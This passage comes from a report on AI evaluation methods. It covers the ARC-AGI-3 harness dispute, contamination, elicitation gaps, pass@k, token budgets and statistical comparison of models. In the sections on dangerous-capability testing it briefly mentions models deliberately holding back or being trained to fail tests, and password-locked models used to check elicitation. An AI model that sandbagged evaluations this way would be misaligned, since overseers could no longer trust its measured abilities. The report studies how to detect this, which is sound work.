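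| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

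Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at max effort. The adapter was cheaper at every setting. On the combinations of game and effort level that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and finished about 3.7 times faster.

The effect of reasoning effort depended on the harness. Scores spanned 45 points in the Standard harness but about three in the adapter, where all were so close to 100% that the test could barely separate the settings. The low setting's score of 17.5% in the Standard harness looks odd because it is half the score with no reasoning effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each result, so the table can't show whether low effort hurt performance or that run went badly.

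Even with the harness fixed, a difference in effort levels can make a comparison unequal. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 30.16% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize had little time, so it tested the model only at high effort. Astra scored 62.7% at max effort, which is 32.5 points higher, but its 54.8% at high effort is only 24.6 points higher. Comparing both models at high effort is fairer but still imperfect, because each company decides for itself what "high" means.

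Much of the press made a worse mismatch, according to *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, by the technology news site TNW. They compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, scored in the Standard harness. TNW had printed the comparison itself without mentioning the harness. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, had also listed the 99.9% among benchmarks the model had maxed out, in a passage that names no harness.

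### The argument over the common harness

ARC Prize wants its main leaderboard to show how well a model handles problems it wasn't prepared for. A shared interface gives models from every provider the same starting point. It also resembles the conditions of the human players, who started without tools, training or advice. ARC Prize thinks a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

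ARC Prize also worries that a score achieved with a custom harness can reflect the intelligence of the harness's designers. In one of its tests, researchers built harnesses using three of the public games, then ran them on the full public set, which they hadn't been able to see. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. On a variant of a game called TR87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On another game, BP35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness.

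The two results support the conclusion that a harness can transfer very well to one new game and fail completely on another. This is narrower than the conclusion The Decoder and ARC Prize draw, which is that success in seen environments doesn't carry over to unseen ones. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* presents one environment as known and the other as unfamiliar, but TR87 wasn't among the three games the researchers used, so both appear to have been new to them. The results also show that the model could read the grid and send moves correctly, since it did both in TR87.

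OpenAI objected to the common harness in July, before Astra's release. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why GPT-5.6 Sol played so badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and short notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning and runs them that way in ChatGPT and Codex. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol's score on the 25 public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many output tokens.

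OpenAI ran this test and has an interest in the result, since its recommendations include using its own newer programming interface. But ARC Prize's later tests of Astra found an even larger gain from the same kind of context management, on games that OpenAI didn't have. Both comparisons report scores only for changing retained reasoning and compaction together, so neither shows how much each contributed.

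The case for testing what customers run is strongest when the feature is general. Keeping a model's earlier reasoning gives it no hint about how to solve a puzzle, and doing so also helps coding agents. But a harness with strategies for a particular type of game may lose most of its value on other work. ARC Prize objects mainly to this specialized kind of feature. It predicted in its own paper that the most general harness ideas would eventually move behind providers' interfaces and become part of the models they sell.

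A minimal harness can also affect some models more than others. If one developer trains its model to rely on hidden reasoning from earlier steps and another trains its model to write everything important in visible notes, the Standard harness takes more away from the first model. The conditions are identical, but they are further from how the first model normally works. The visual-identification rule put the F-15 in a similar position.

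Adapter scores are also hard to compare, because testers can't inspect the hidden reasoning the adapter preserves and each provider's adapter may be engineered differently. Astra's 99.9% is little help in judging whether it is better than a rival whose provider has no comparable adapter or whose adapter nobody has tested. ARC Prize now plans to report results from both harnesses with separate labels. For a model with both scores, the difference shows how much its performance depends on its provider's context management.

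### Prior exposure to the tasks

A system that has already seen the tasks can win even when all other conditions are equal. If test material has entered a model's training data, researchers call it contamination. The harness can also contain the answers. ARC Prize published a harness that scores 100% on every public ARC-AGI-3 game by replaying human moves, to show that a high score on those games need not involve any skill.

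Private tasks prevent this direct copying, but a developer can still train on close imitations. A model can generate new puzzles in the style of the public ones, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Millions of these puzzles could cover most of what a similar private set contains. ARC Prize believes something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks, in which solvers infer the rule that turns one coloured grid into another.

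Some of the evidence comes from the reasoning of Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model. ARC Prize gave it grids in which numbers stood for colours, without naming the benchmark or saying which number meant which colour. The model still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. This is good evidence that the training data contained ARC material, but it doesn't show how much the material raised the score. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, leaves open whether the overfitting was accidental or intentional.

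ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games and 110 private ones, which its designers deliberately made different from the public games. Half of the private games, called the semi-private set, are for testing commercial models, whose providers necessarily receive each game as the model plays it. ARC Prize requires the providers to agree not to keep any of the data, but accepts that some may leak over time. The other half are for its prize competition, and very few people have access to them.

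ARC Prize also watches for leaks by comparing public and semi-private scores, because a narrowing gap can mean that the semi-private games have become familiar. But the 2026 paper describes the public games as easier, while the current testing policy describes them as harder. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the official leaderboard, which fits the paper better, though one model's scores aren't enough to establish which set is easier. The gap is a poor sign of a leak until testers know which set is harder for a model that hasn't been exposed to either.

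Artificial Analysis (2026) said it added more private test sets to its index in September to prevent gaming. IT之家 reports that private tasks or hidden answers account for 60% of the weight in version 5. The top model's lead over the best open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) grew from 3 points on version 4.3 to 12 on version 5. IT之家 attributes this to the removal of scores that developers had inflated by optimising for public questions.

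That explanation is plausible but unproven. Version 5 also gave much more weight to long agent tasks, and open-weight models may be worse at those. To separate the two causes, Artificial Analysis would need to compare the same models on public and private tasks of the same type and difficulty. The 12-point gap also depends on counting Kimi K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model. It scored 46, but its developer hadn't yet released the weights. The best model that people could already download scored 32, a gap of 26 points.

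Outsiders can't check private tests for broken questions or wrong answers. Artificial Analysis partly makes up for this by publishing its prompts and a sample of the AA-Briefcase tasks.

### Drug trials and the rival's dose

Unequal conditions can arise by accident, as seems to have happened when ARC Prize's harness discarded Sol's reasoning, but a tester with something to gain may also choose them. Drug companies have this incentive whenever they pay for a trial of their own drug against a competitor's. Giving the competitor's drug at too low a dose makes it look ineffective, while giving too high a dose, or raising the dose too quickly, makes its side effects look worse. The trial can be unfair in either of these ways even if it is randomised and its results are recorded honestly.

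In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of these three drugs and other newer antipsychotics, which are used mainly for schizophrenia. They searched a medical database and conference proceedings and found 42 reports, 33 of them funded by drug companies. They removed the drug names and doses from the abstracts of the company-funded trials, and two physicians who didn't know the sponsors judged which drug each abstract favoured. The physicians judged that 90% of the abstracts favoured the sponsor's drug.

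The title describes what happened when different companies tested the same drugs. Each company's trials tended to favour its own product, so the published conclusions contradicted each other. Two of the researchers, who knew which company had sponsored each trial, then searched the full reports for possible causes. They found potential bias in the doses and how quickly they rose, the choice of patients, the statistics and the wording of the results.

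The 90% figure doesn't measure how much any one of these contributed. Companies may also have run trials mainly where they expected to win, or left losing trials unpublished. Even if they did, the winning trials aren't a fair guide to which drug is better, and a doctor who read only one company's trials would have been misled.

A developer that compares its new model with a competitor's can choose conditions that favor its own. It can run its own model at maximum effort in a harness it has refined for months, and the competitor's at the default setting in a generic harness. Every number in the resulting table may be accurate, but the comparison is still unfair, and readers can detect this only if the developer publishes the settings.

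### A short protocol

Four steps would remove most of these problems.

1. Register the conditions before the first scored run. The plan should name the model versions, effort settings, harnesses, tools, budgets, number of attempts, scoring rule and main comparison. It should also cover what happens when a run breaks or overspends. ARC Prize's policy sets a limit of $10,000 per run, yet each of the twelve Astra runs in the table cost more than $17,000. ARC Prize published those costs, so readers can see the departure, but a plan with a rule for exceptions would also have explained it.

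2. Give each system equal tuning effort. Each should get the same number of working hours, the same practice tasks and the same money for trial runs, with the scored tasks kept out of reach. Each developer should have a chance to check its model's settings beforehand, which would catch a harness that discards reasoning the model needs. Equal hours may still favour the model that the testers know better, so they should record who did the tuning and what they tried.

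3. Publish the settings and the actual use of tokens, time and money along with the scores. Configuration files and prompts let others repeat the test, and records of individual runs let them look for faults. ARC Prize posts replays of ARC-AGI-3 games move by move. Where the budget allows, testers should run both the common-harness and best-harness designs and label every score with its harness.

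4. Have a party without a stake run the test. Complete independence is rare, because the companies with the most money for testing are often the ones that make the models. ARC Prize accepts donations from AI developers, but it discloses them, gives donors no say over methods or publication dates, and bars staff with an interest in a developer from decisions about testing it. Three outside academics review its methods, though not each result. If no outsider is available, rival developers can each run both systems under the registered plan and publish whatever they find.

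## Bringing each system to its best performance

Testers can give two systems equal tuning effort and still leave both far below their best. Bringing out a trained model's best performance is called elicitation, and the shortfall left by poor technique, the elicitation gap, can be larger than the difference between rivals. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study that gives Claude Sonnet 3.5 a score of 33% on SWE-bench Verified with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. A rival scoring 50% would rank above Claude in the first case and below it in the second. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), METR had already found that elicitation changed results on some agent tasks much more than the choice of model version did.

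### An elicitation experiment in order

In 2024, METR set out an early procedure in its guidelines for testing whether an agent has dangerous abilities. METR called its advice informed guesswork because it hadn't yet run the whole procedure. AISI later wrote a checklist for its own research teams, and the 2026 NAAIMES guidance refers evaluators to it. The NAAIMES guidance leaves agent tests to other documents but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

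The testers start with a baseline, a simple and fully recorded set-up that they compare every later change against. For a coding agent, the baseline might be a plain prompt, a command line, a standard harness and a limit of 2 million tokens per task.

The testers then divide the tasks into three groups. NAAIMES suggests two to five exploratory tasks for trying things by hand, 70 to 80% of the tasks for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score. The testers don't look at the final group until they have finished tuning, because otherwise they would mistake luck for improvement. Suppose they try twenty equally good prompts on 50 tasks, and each prompt has a 50% chance of solving each task. The best of the twenty will typically score about 63% by luck alone.

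A pilot run on the exploratory tasks shows whether the test works at all. Testers can also compare the results with the developer's published scores. A large shortfall may mean the company hosting the model has compressed it to save money or set it up incorrectly.

Next, the testers read transcripts of failed runs. METR sorts failures into three types and treats each differently:

- Spurious failures have little to do with ability and an easy fix that works for almost any task. For example, the harness cuts off the instructions, or the agent refuses on ethical grounds or submits an unchecked answer with most of its tokens left. The testers fix these even during the final test, by repairing the fault and rerunning the task or by counting the run as a success.
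- Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model misunderstands a difficult technical idea. The testers try to fix them on the tuning tasks but let them stand in the final test.
- Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of tokens, but one that checks less will make more mistakes. The testers may patch these failures everywhere, or work on them during tuning and accept what remains.

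METR lets testers stop tuning once they have dealt with every major type of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing.

Counting a repaired run as a success makes sense in a test for dangerous capabilities, where underestimating the system is the worse mistake. In a comparison between products, it could give either system undeserved points. Testers should make the same repairs for both systems and publish the scores with and without them. METR also warns that exclusions and reruns should never lower the total score, to guard against a developer that wants its model to look weak.

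After the repairs, the testers add one technique at a time and record how much it improved performance and the resources it used. The following log is an invented example for a coding agent with 150 tuning tasks.

| Change | Score on tuning tasks | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 31% | $0.50 |
| Repair a fault that cut off long instructions | 40% | $0.60 |
| Prompt the agent to run the project's tests before submitting | 46% | $0.80 |
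| Add a tool for searching the code | 47% | $0.80 |
| Raise the budget from 2 to 10 million tokens | 55% | $2.20 |
| Make three attempts and submit the one that passes the most tests | 60% | $6.60 |
| Switch to a harness that checks each step | 62% | $7.50 |
| Fine-tune the model (train it further) on successful runs | 63% | $7.50 |

Finally, the testers run the baseline and the finished system once each on 50 held-out tasks and get 30% and 58%. The elicitation gap at the baseline was therefore about 28 points, or more if they missed something. The finished system's drop from 63% to 58% is a difference of two or three tasks, which could easily be chance. A drop to 40% would suggest overfitting, meaning they had tuned the system to the particular tasks they practised on.

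METR lists other warning signs. Frequent failure on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation. Widely varying scores on repeated runs of one task, such as 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10, may mean that the instructions have two reasonable readings or that the agent sometimes crashes.

A more elaborate harness can lower a model's scores. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tested five models on 200 questions. A harness that broke up each question and combined the partial answers lowered scores by 5.5 to 30 points. A prompt that only asked the model to reason first changed scores by −0.4 to +5.5 points.

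Even a real gain may not come from the harness's design. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a harness that made the agent stop and report difficulties used more tokens than the baseline in every comparison. Within each ARC-AGI-3 set-up, the harnesses with higher average scores also had higher average costs. The extra tokens may have caused the gains, but successful agents also reach more levels and so use more tokens. A tester can separate the two explanations by giving the baseline the same extra token budget.

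Testers can now have a model do some of the harness-building. Over 72 runs, *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had strong models build harnesses for weaker ones and test those harnesses on 5% of the tasks. The weaker models improved by large margins. On average, they scored only 0.021 higher on that 5% than on the full set, so there was little overfitting. The choice of builder mattered more than the number of checks. In a head-to-head test, having the same builder prepare each side's harness on the same budget would make it easier to equalize tuning effort.

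### Repeated attempts

When attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the general formula for pass@k is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds 15% of the time has an 80% chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

Testers have to estimate p. If they run n attempts, count c successes and put c/n into the formula, the result is too low on average. For example, an agent that succeeds half the time has a true pass@2 of 75%. Two test runs will give no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time and two a quarter of the time. The formula gives 0%, 75% and 100% in those cases, so the average estimate is 62.5%.

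An unbiased estimator uses every possible group of k attempts from the n that the testers recorded:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, or zero if b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of groups that contain only failures. In the two-run example, the estimator gives 0, 100% and 100%, which average to the correct 75% when weighted by their probabilities. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of ten attempts and the testers want pass@5. There are 252 ways to choose five attempts from ten, and 21 ways to choose five from the seven failures, so the estimate is 1 − 21/252, or 91.7%. Putting 3/10 into the simple formula would give 83.2%.

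Testers must calculate pass@k for each task before averaging. If an agent always solves one task and never solves another, its pass@5 across the two is 50%, because extra attempts don't help with the second task. Applying the formula 1 − (1 − p)^5 to its average success rate of 50% would wrongly give 97%.

Pass@k overstates useful ability when nobody can tell which attempt is right. A programmer can run ten patches through a reliable set of tests, and an attacker knows when a password works. But a client who receives ten conflicting legal opinions and picks one at random does no better than with a single opinion. If the 15% agent wrote them, its pass@10 would be 80%, yet the client would still get a correct opinion only 15% of the time. If a checker could find a correct opinion in 60% of the cases where there was one, that would rise to 48%. Guessing also inflates pass@k, because ten random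 guesses at a question with four options include the right answer 94% of the time.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, working mainly at AISI, let models submit many answers in a single run. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions in many fields, resubmission added 25.2 points when models received feedback on whether each answer was correct and 9.3 points when they didn't. Few people asking such questions have an answer key, so most couldn't give a model that feedback.

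Even without this feedback, McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last submission lowered scores on most of their benchmarks. Scores fell most on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. On SWE-bench Pro, models that found a correct answer kept it. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

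### Scores at different budgets

McFadyen and colleagues also measured how scores rose with the token budget. A tester doesn't need separate runs for each budget. If one set of runs goes up to 10 million tokens and the log records the token count at each success, the tester can calculate the share of runs that had succeeded by 1 million tokens, 2 million and so on, and plot score against budget.

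To judge whether a curve had flattened, they compared the score y at the largest budget, B, with the score at half that budget:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2))/log₁₀ 2

The gain, g, is the number of percentage points a system's score rises per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve was called flat if g was below 1. If a system scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 60.2% at 10 million, g is about 0.7 and the curve is flat. If it scores 61% at 10 million, g is about 3.3 and the curve is still rising.

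They ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. The table gives averages across the models. The last column compares using the whole tested budget on one run with splitting it among ten shorter runs and counting a success if any of them succeeds.

| Benchmark | Usual budget → tested budget | Gain from larger budget | One long run → ten short runs |
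|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (software) | 16M → 30M tokens | 0.3 points | 67.3% → 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3M → 10M | 1.3 points | 65.7% → 72.0% |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1M → 10M | 11.7 points | 62.5% → 65.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 → 5M | 11.9 points | 41.7% → 60.6% |
| HealthBench | 16,000 → 10M | 0.3 points | 50.1% → 78.4% |

Individual models differed widely, and the FrontierMath figures come from only 12 problems. Scores on the two software benchmarks gained little from larger budgets because the usual budgets were already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that these scores rose by about 25% between 1 and 10 million tokens.

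Cyber tasks needed even larger token budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, found that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit was raised from 10 to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models tested on a set of short cyber tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

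If the curve is still rising at the end, the last score is only a lower bound on what the system can do. The curve's shape also matters when comparing old and new models. AISI found that newer models gained more from a larger budget, while McFadyen and colleagues found that they gained less from splitting the budget into ten short runs. On FrontierMath, three of the four newest models did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. A tester who kept using many short attempts, which had suited last year's model, would underrate its successor.

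### Where "5 to 20 times" comes from

AISI says that elicitation can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute, but gives no source. The figures match a December 2023 study by Davidson, Denain and colleagues. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reviewed techniques applied to a model after its main training. Epoch AI, a research organisation where one of them worked, summarised the gains as equivalent to 5 to 20 times more compute at less than 1% of the cost.

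Davidson and colleagues called their measure the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score using a technique. They estimated the compute C′ that a model without the technique would need to reach the same score, and the gain is C′/C. For example, Toolformer was a small model further trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts and arithmetic, though GPT-3 was trained with about 20 times as much compute. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20.

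Most techniques had gains of more than 5-fold and some had gains of more than 20-fold, so 20 was not an upper limit. The gains were often limited to certain tasks. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900-fold on instruction-following but none on many other language tests. Some techniques cost little to develop but a lot to run. Choosing the best of 100 candidate answers gave a gain of more than 26-fold on a mathematics test, at 200 times the running cost.

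Davidson and colleagues used results from other papers rather than running their own experiments, and they didn't place much confidence in any single estimate. Testers also can't multiply the gains together. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, a preliminary analysis that uses the same measure, lists problems with that measure and calls for experiments on how well techniques combine.

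The age of the evidence matters most. The study covered models from 2023 and earlier, many of which had no tools and didn't reason step by step unless prompted. Developers now build both into their products, so much of what counted as elicitation then is part of the baseline today. The figure of 5 to 20 is good evidence that elicitation mattered a great deal for those models, but weak evidence of how much a tester might be missing in a 2026 model. The newer budget curves are a better guide, though they measure gains in points and tokens and don't convert them into training compute.

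### How far to push

A tester can always try more elicitation, so they have to decide whose effort the test should represent. A company whose staff will type plain requests into a finished product should test it with plain requests. If the company will pay an engineer to spend two weeks adapting the system, it is fair to allow two weeks of tuning before the test. When testing for dangerous capabilities, AISI considers the attacker's skill with elicitation techniques, knowledge of the subject and money for computing.

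At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, a run on its cyber tasks cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Even a lone amateur could afford that, so a test that stops at 10 million tokens would understate the budget available to attackers.

Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on these tests, suggests choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If twenty runs cost $10 each and two succeed, each success costs $100. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so the cost per success is high. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern on their harder tasks.

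The lowest point on that curve is a sensible budget for a business that wants work done cheaply, but testing for danger requires a larger one. An attacker who expects to steal $100,000 would pay $1,000 for a success that costs $100 at the most economical budget, and some tasks may succeed only with more expensive runs.

The methods available for improving a model's performance depend on access as well as money. Someone using a model through a website can change the prompt and perhaps the harness, but someone who has downloaded or stolen the model can also fine-tune it. METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning in tests for dangerous capabilities, partly because the model could be stolen and partly because its developer might have trained it to fail the specific tasks in the test.

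### When a failure is evidence of inability

The main objection to all this work is that it can prove that a system can do a task, but never that it can't. Even after a hundred failures, a combination of prompt, tools and budget that nobody tried might still work.

Repeating the same run only helps estimate how often an agent succeeds in that set-up. If an agent had a 5% chance of success per run, the chance that 60 independent runs would all fail is less than 5%. Sixty failures are therefore good evidence that its success rate in that set-up is below 5%. But if the harness discards information the agent needs, the agent could keep failing there and still succeed on its first run in a better harness.

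Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies in *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* by narrowing the claim to how much harm a particular model could do in one fixed deployment, with the methods that exist now. If the danger comes from human attackers, testers need a team at least as good at elicitation as those attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, which would probably outnumber the lone terrorists likely to use the model and be more skilled than them. If that team fails, those terrorists will probably fail too.

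The team doesn't have to outdo every other researcher, because when someone publishes a better technique, the team can read about it as easily as an attacker can and rerun the test. This works as long as the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can restrict it after a bad result. Once people have downloaded a model, the developer can't take it back, so a test before release would also have to allow for techniques that nobody has invented yet.

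A low score is harder to fix when the model itself causes it, for instance by refusing, imitating a mediocre human or deliberately holding back. Testers can fine-tune the model on similar tasks, using good solutions or rewards for success. This should remove the bad habit if it also appears on the training tasks and lowers the model's results there. Refusing is a simple habit, so a few examples may be enough to remove it. If the model still fails on new tasks of the same kind after training, a lack of ability becomes a more likely explanation.

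Redwood describes several ways this can go wrong. With only ten dangerous tasks, five for training and five for scoring, training may never expose a problem that occurs in only one of the scored tasks. Human solutions can also be bad examples for an AI system to copy. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training them to work like humans might make them worse. Training with rewards avoids this problem, but it can reinforce only strategies the model tries.

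Fine-tuning can also teach a model a skill it didn't have, so success after training may overstate what the original model could do for an ordinary user. This doesn't matter if attackers could do the same training.

Testers can check their elicitation on a model with a known hidden ability. They train the model to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password, then see whether a team without the password can restore its full performance. METR suggests this as an option. Redwood warns that a deliberately trained habit may be easier to remove than one that arose naturally. The check also can't reveal whether the model has abilities beyond those the testers have seen.

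Evaluators can also cite diminishing returns as evidence that a system is near its best performance, but this evidence is convincing only if they have tried different kinds of change. If three weeks of work raised the score by 25 points and the fourth week added nothing, a fifth is less likely to help. A different technique may still raise the score substantially. On HealthBench, increasing the budget from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added almost nothing, yet splitting the same budget into ten attempts raised the success rate by 28 points. On ARC-AGI-3, changing the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score well above the best it had reached with more reasoning effort.

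A safety margin allows for improvements that evaluators missed. Davidson and colleagues suggest that protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their margin is large enough. They don't have to rule out that another team would find a way by trying 100 strategies.

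Evaluators should base the size of the margin on experience. METR recommends asking a second team to beat the evaluators' score and later comparing the forecast with what people actually achieved. Suppose outside teams improved on an evaluator's final scores for five earlier models by 4 to 12 points. If the danger threshold is 50%, a new model that scores 30% would stay below it even after a 12-point gain, but one that scores 42% could cross it. Five models are too few to rule out a larger gain from a new technique. A gain as large as the 29-point gap for Claude Sonnet 3.5 would put even the model that scored 30% over the threshold.

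## Turning scores into a ranking and a limit

After testers tune two systems and run them on the same tasks, they have to separate real differences in the scores from luck before they can rank the systems. They also need results from tasks both within and beyond a system's abilities to find its limit.

### Comparing results task by task

Suppose agents A and B attempt the same 200 tasks, with these results:

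| | B solves the task | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A solves the task | 100 | 20 |
| A fails | 8 | 72 |

On 200 tasks, agent A scores 60% and agent B scores 54%. Another 200 tasks of the same kind would give slightly different scores. The standard error measures how much scores typically vary between such samples. For a pass-or-fail score p on n tasks, it is √(p(1 − p)/n), or about 3.5 points for each agent here.

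Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives two formulas for the variance of the gap, which is the square of its standard error. If the agents had faced separate sets of tasks, the variance would be

V(unpaired) = (Var(A) + Var(B))/n

where Var(A) is how much A's results vary from task to task. When both agents attempt the same tasks, testers can subtract one result from the other on each task. The variance is then

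V(paired) = (Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B))/n

The covariance, Cov(A, B), is positive when the agents tend to succeed on the same tasks. In this example, the unpaired formula gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 95% confidence interval for A's lead runs from about −4 to 16 points. The paired formula gives a standard error of 2.6 points and an interval from about 1 to 11. Both intervals come from the same results, but only the second excludes zero. Measuring the gap as precisely with separate sets of tasks would take about 720 tasks per agent.

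Pairing works because some tasks are hard for both agents, so an unlucky draw of hard tasks lowers both scores and leaves the gap almost unchanged. Only the 28 tasks that one agent solved and the other failed show which is better, and A solved 20 of them.

If the two agents' results vary equally, pairing multiplies the variance by 1 − r, where r is the correlation between their results. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves it. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third, but this is an arithmetic error, as his formula gives one half.

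The correlation between two models' task scores differs from pair to pair. On the software tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), it was 0.42 for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) points out that, because of this variation, a leaderboard generally can't give each model one error bar that is right for every comparison. Readers can't do a paired comparison from average scores alone, so testers should publish the result for each task.

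Part of the variance in a score comes from the system rather than the choice of tasks, since a language model may solve a problem once and fail it the next time. Running each task K times and averaging the results divides this part by K. Miller works through a case in which the chance of success on a task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. Two runs per task cut the total variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two-thirds, so reducing it further requires more tasks.

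Tasks often come in related groups, which makes a test less informative than its size suggests. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions in 588 groups, because many questions share a passage. Miller found that the standard error was three times as large once he accounted for the grouping. Ten bug reports from one software project could be related in the same way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small, so the true standard errors would be roughly 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

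That paper also checks its analysis by comparing two batches of runs from the same model, where any difference must be due to chance. If the analysis reports a significant difference in far more than 5% of such comparisons, its error bars are too small.

### Six successes against three

Attack exercises on a simulated network are too slow and expensive to run hundreds of times. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one such exercise, The Last Ones, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

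Fisher's exact test shows how easily chance could produce this gap. Imagine that the two models are equally good, and that the nine successes fall at random among the twenty runs. The probability that exactly six belong to Mythos Preview is

C(10, 6) × C(10, 3)/C(20, 9) = 25,200/167,960

or 15%. Including the more lopsided splits of 7–2, 8–1 and 9–0 raises this to 18.5%. GPT-5.5 could equally have come out ahead by the same margins, which doubles the figure to 37%. The p-value is therefore about 0.37, far above the usual cut-off of 0.05.

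The result still slightly favours Mythos Preview, and it doesn't show that the models are equal. If their true success rates were 60% and 30%, testers would need about 40 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of a significant result.

The same arithmetic applies to the two versions of Mythos Preview. AISI found that the earlier version completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts and the newer one in 6 of 10, a difference that also has a p-value of 0.37. AISI cites the newer version as an example of a notable jump in capability without a new model release. Its better evidence is that the newer version completed Cooling Tower, an industrial exercise no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave GPT-5.5's count as 2 of 10, a few days before AISI reported 3 of 10.

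Testers can get more information from each run by counting the steps it completed. Under pass-or-fail scoring, a run that stops at step 31 gets the same score as one that stops at step 2. The earlier Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. But the sample is still ten runs, all on one simulated network. The steps within a run aren't separate tests, because an agent that gets stuck early never reaches the later ones.

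### Ratings from wins and losses

Some tests produce a winner rather than a score. On Chatbot Arena, a website now called LM Arena, anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Ranking models by their share of wins would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. The Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each model a rating R and assumes that

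P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

A computer searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. The 400 puts the ratings on the Elo scale, so readers often call them Elo scores. Traditional Elo systems, however, adjust a player's rating after each game instead of fitting all the results at once.

The probability that one model beats another depends only on the difference between their ratings. For a 30-point lead, 10^(−30/400) is 0.841, so the stronger model's chance of winning is 1/1.841, or 54.3%, and it would lose almost half its contests. The table shows how many direct votes between two models would give an 80% chance of a significant result, ignoring ties.

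| Rating gap | Stronger model's share of wins | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 30 points | 54.3% | about 1,050 |
| 10 points | 51.4% | about 9,500 |

If the gap between two models is a third as large, telling them apart takes about nine times as many votes. A leaderboard with too few votes can still rank the models, but the order of neighbouring models may be due to chance.

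### When chess engine testers stop

Chess engine programmers look for even smaller differences. A useful change to a strong engine may add 2 Elo points, which means scoring 50.3% against the old version. Detecting that would take more than 200,000 games if every game had a winner, though frequent draws reduce the number.

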